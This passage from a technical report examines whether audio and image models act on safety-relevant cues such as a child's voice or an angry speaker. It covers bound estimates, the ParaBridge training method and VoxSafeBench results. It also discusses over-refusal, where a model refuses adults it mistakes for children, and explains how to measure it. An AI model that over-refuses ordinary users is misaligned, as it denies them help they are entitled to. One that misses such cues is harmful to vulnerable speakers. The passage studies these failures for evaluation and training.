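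In these tests, the experimenters knew which cue mattered and wrote it down correctly, but an assistant would have to produce the description itself. Gemini-3-Pro recognised a child's voice 83.1% of the time when asked, and responded appropriately to 85.0% of the written cues. If these rates are independent, describing the speaker first would produce an appropriate response about 71% of the time, well above the current 39.5%. For anger, the same calculation gives about 21%, only slightly above the current 16.3%.

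Even an imperfect description lowers the bound. Suppose a model describes 27 of the 30 children and 4 of the 70 adults as children. The best rule then makes 4 errors among the 31 speakers described as children and 3 among the other 69, so the minimum falls from 30 errors to 7.

An open-ended description is harder to get right than an answer to a question about age, because it has to include the relevant detail without a question pointing to it, and most details of a scene are irrelevant. Lost detail may be one reason Qwen3.5-4B's safety score fell when Ma and colleagues replaced images with ordinary captions.

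### What data the target channel must still supply

The right data depend on why the model fails.

| Cause of failure | How to detect it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses the cue | It fails a direct question about the cue | Recordings or images labelled with the cue, without refusal labels |
| The model can recognise the cue but does not act on it | It passes the direct question and handles the written cue, but fails on the original input | Examples with the same words and different correct answers |
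| The model does not know the right response | It fails even with the cue written out | Examples of good responses, which can be typed |

Typed examples with written cues could therefore address part of the problem with angry speakers. For the model to use a cue it hears, some training has to include recordings in which that cue matters. Yang and colleagues built pairs of such recordings, with different kinds of speaker saying the same neutral words, and trained only the layers that carry information about the speaker and the meaning of the request.

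The amount of data can be small. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ParaBridge*, trained Qwen3-Omni with 1,000 recordings in which a child was speaking or audible in the background. For each recording, the training works as follows:

1. The model answers the request normally.
2. The same model receives the request again with a reminder to consider the voice and the background, and computes its own probabilities for each next token of the answer from step 1.
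3. The training program moves the model's normal probabilities towards those it gives with the reminder.

No one has to write or label the responses. On VoxSafeBench, the average rate of appropriate responses without a reminder rose from 14.6% to 40.3%, while the original model reached only 29.0% with the reminder. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by at most 0.4 points. The developers still had to choose recordings in which the voice or background should change the answer, and that choice supplied information that unlabelled recordings lack.

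The gains carried over unevenly to other cues. The rate for emotional speech, which was not in the training data, rose from 0% to 55.6%, while the rate for impaired speech rose only from 8.0% to 14.9%. Even for a child's voice, which was in the training data, the rate reached only 18.4%. The emotion result should be read with some caution because the original model with a reminder scored 29.4% in this study but 1.3% in the VoxSafeBench results. A developer should therefore test each cue separately instead of assuming that training on one covers the rest.

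The test set also needs recordings of people who should get an ordinary answer. For the drill question, these are adults with a range of ages, accents and voices using the same words, because a model that mistakes adults with high voices for children would refuse them repeatedly. With 400 such recordings and a true over-refusal rate of 5%, the measured rate would typically fall between about 3% and 7%.
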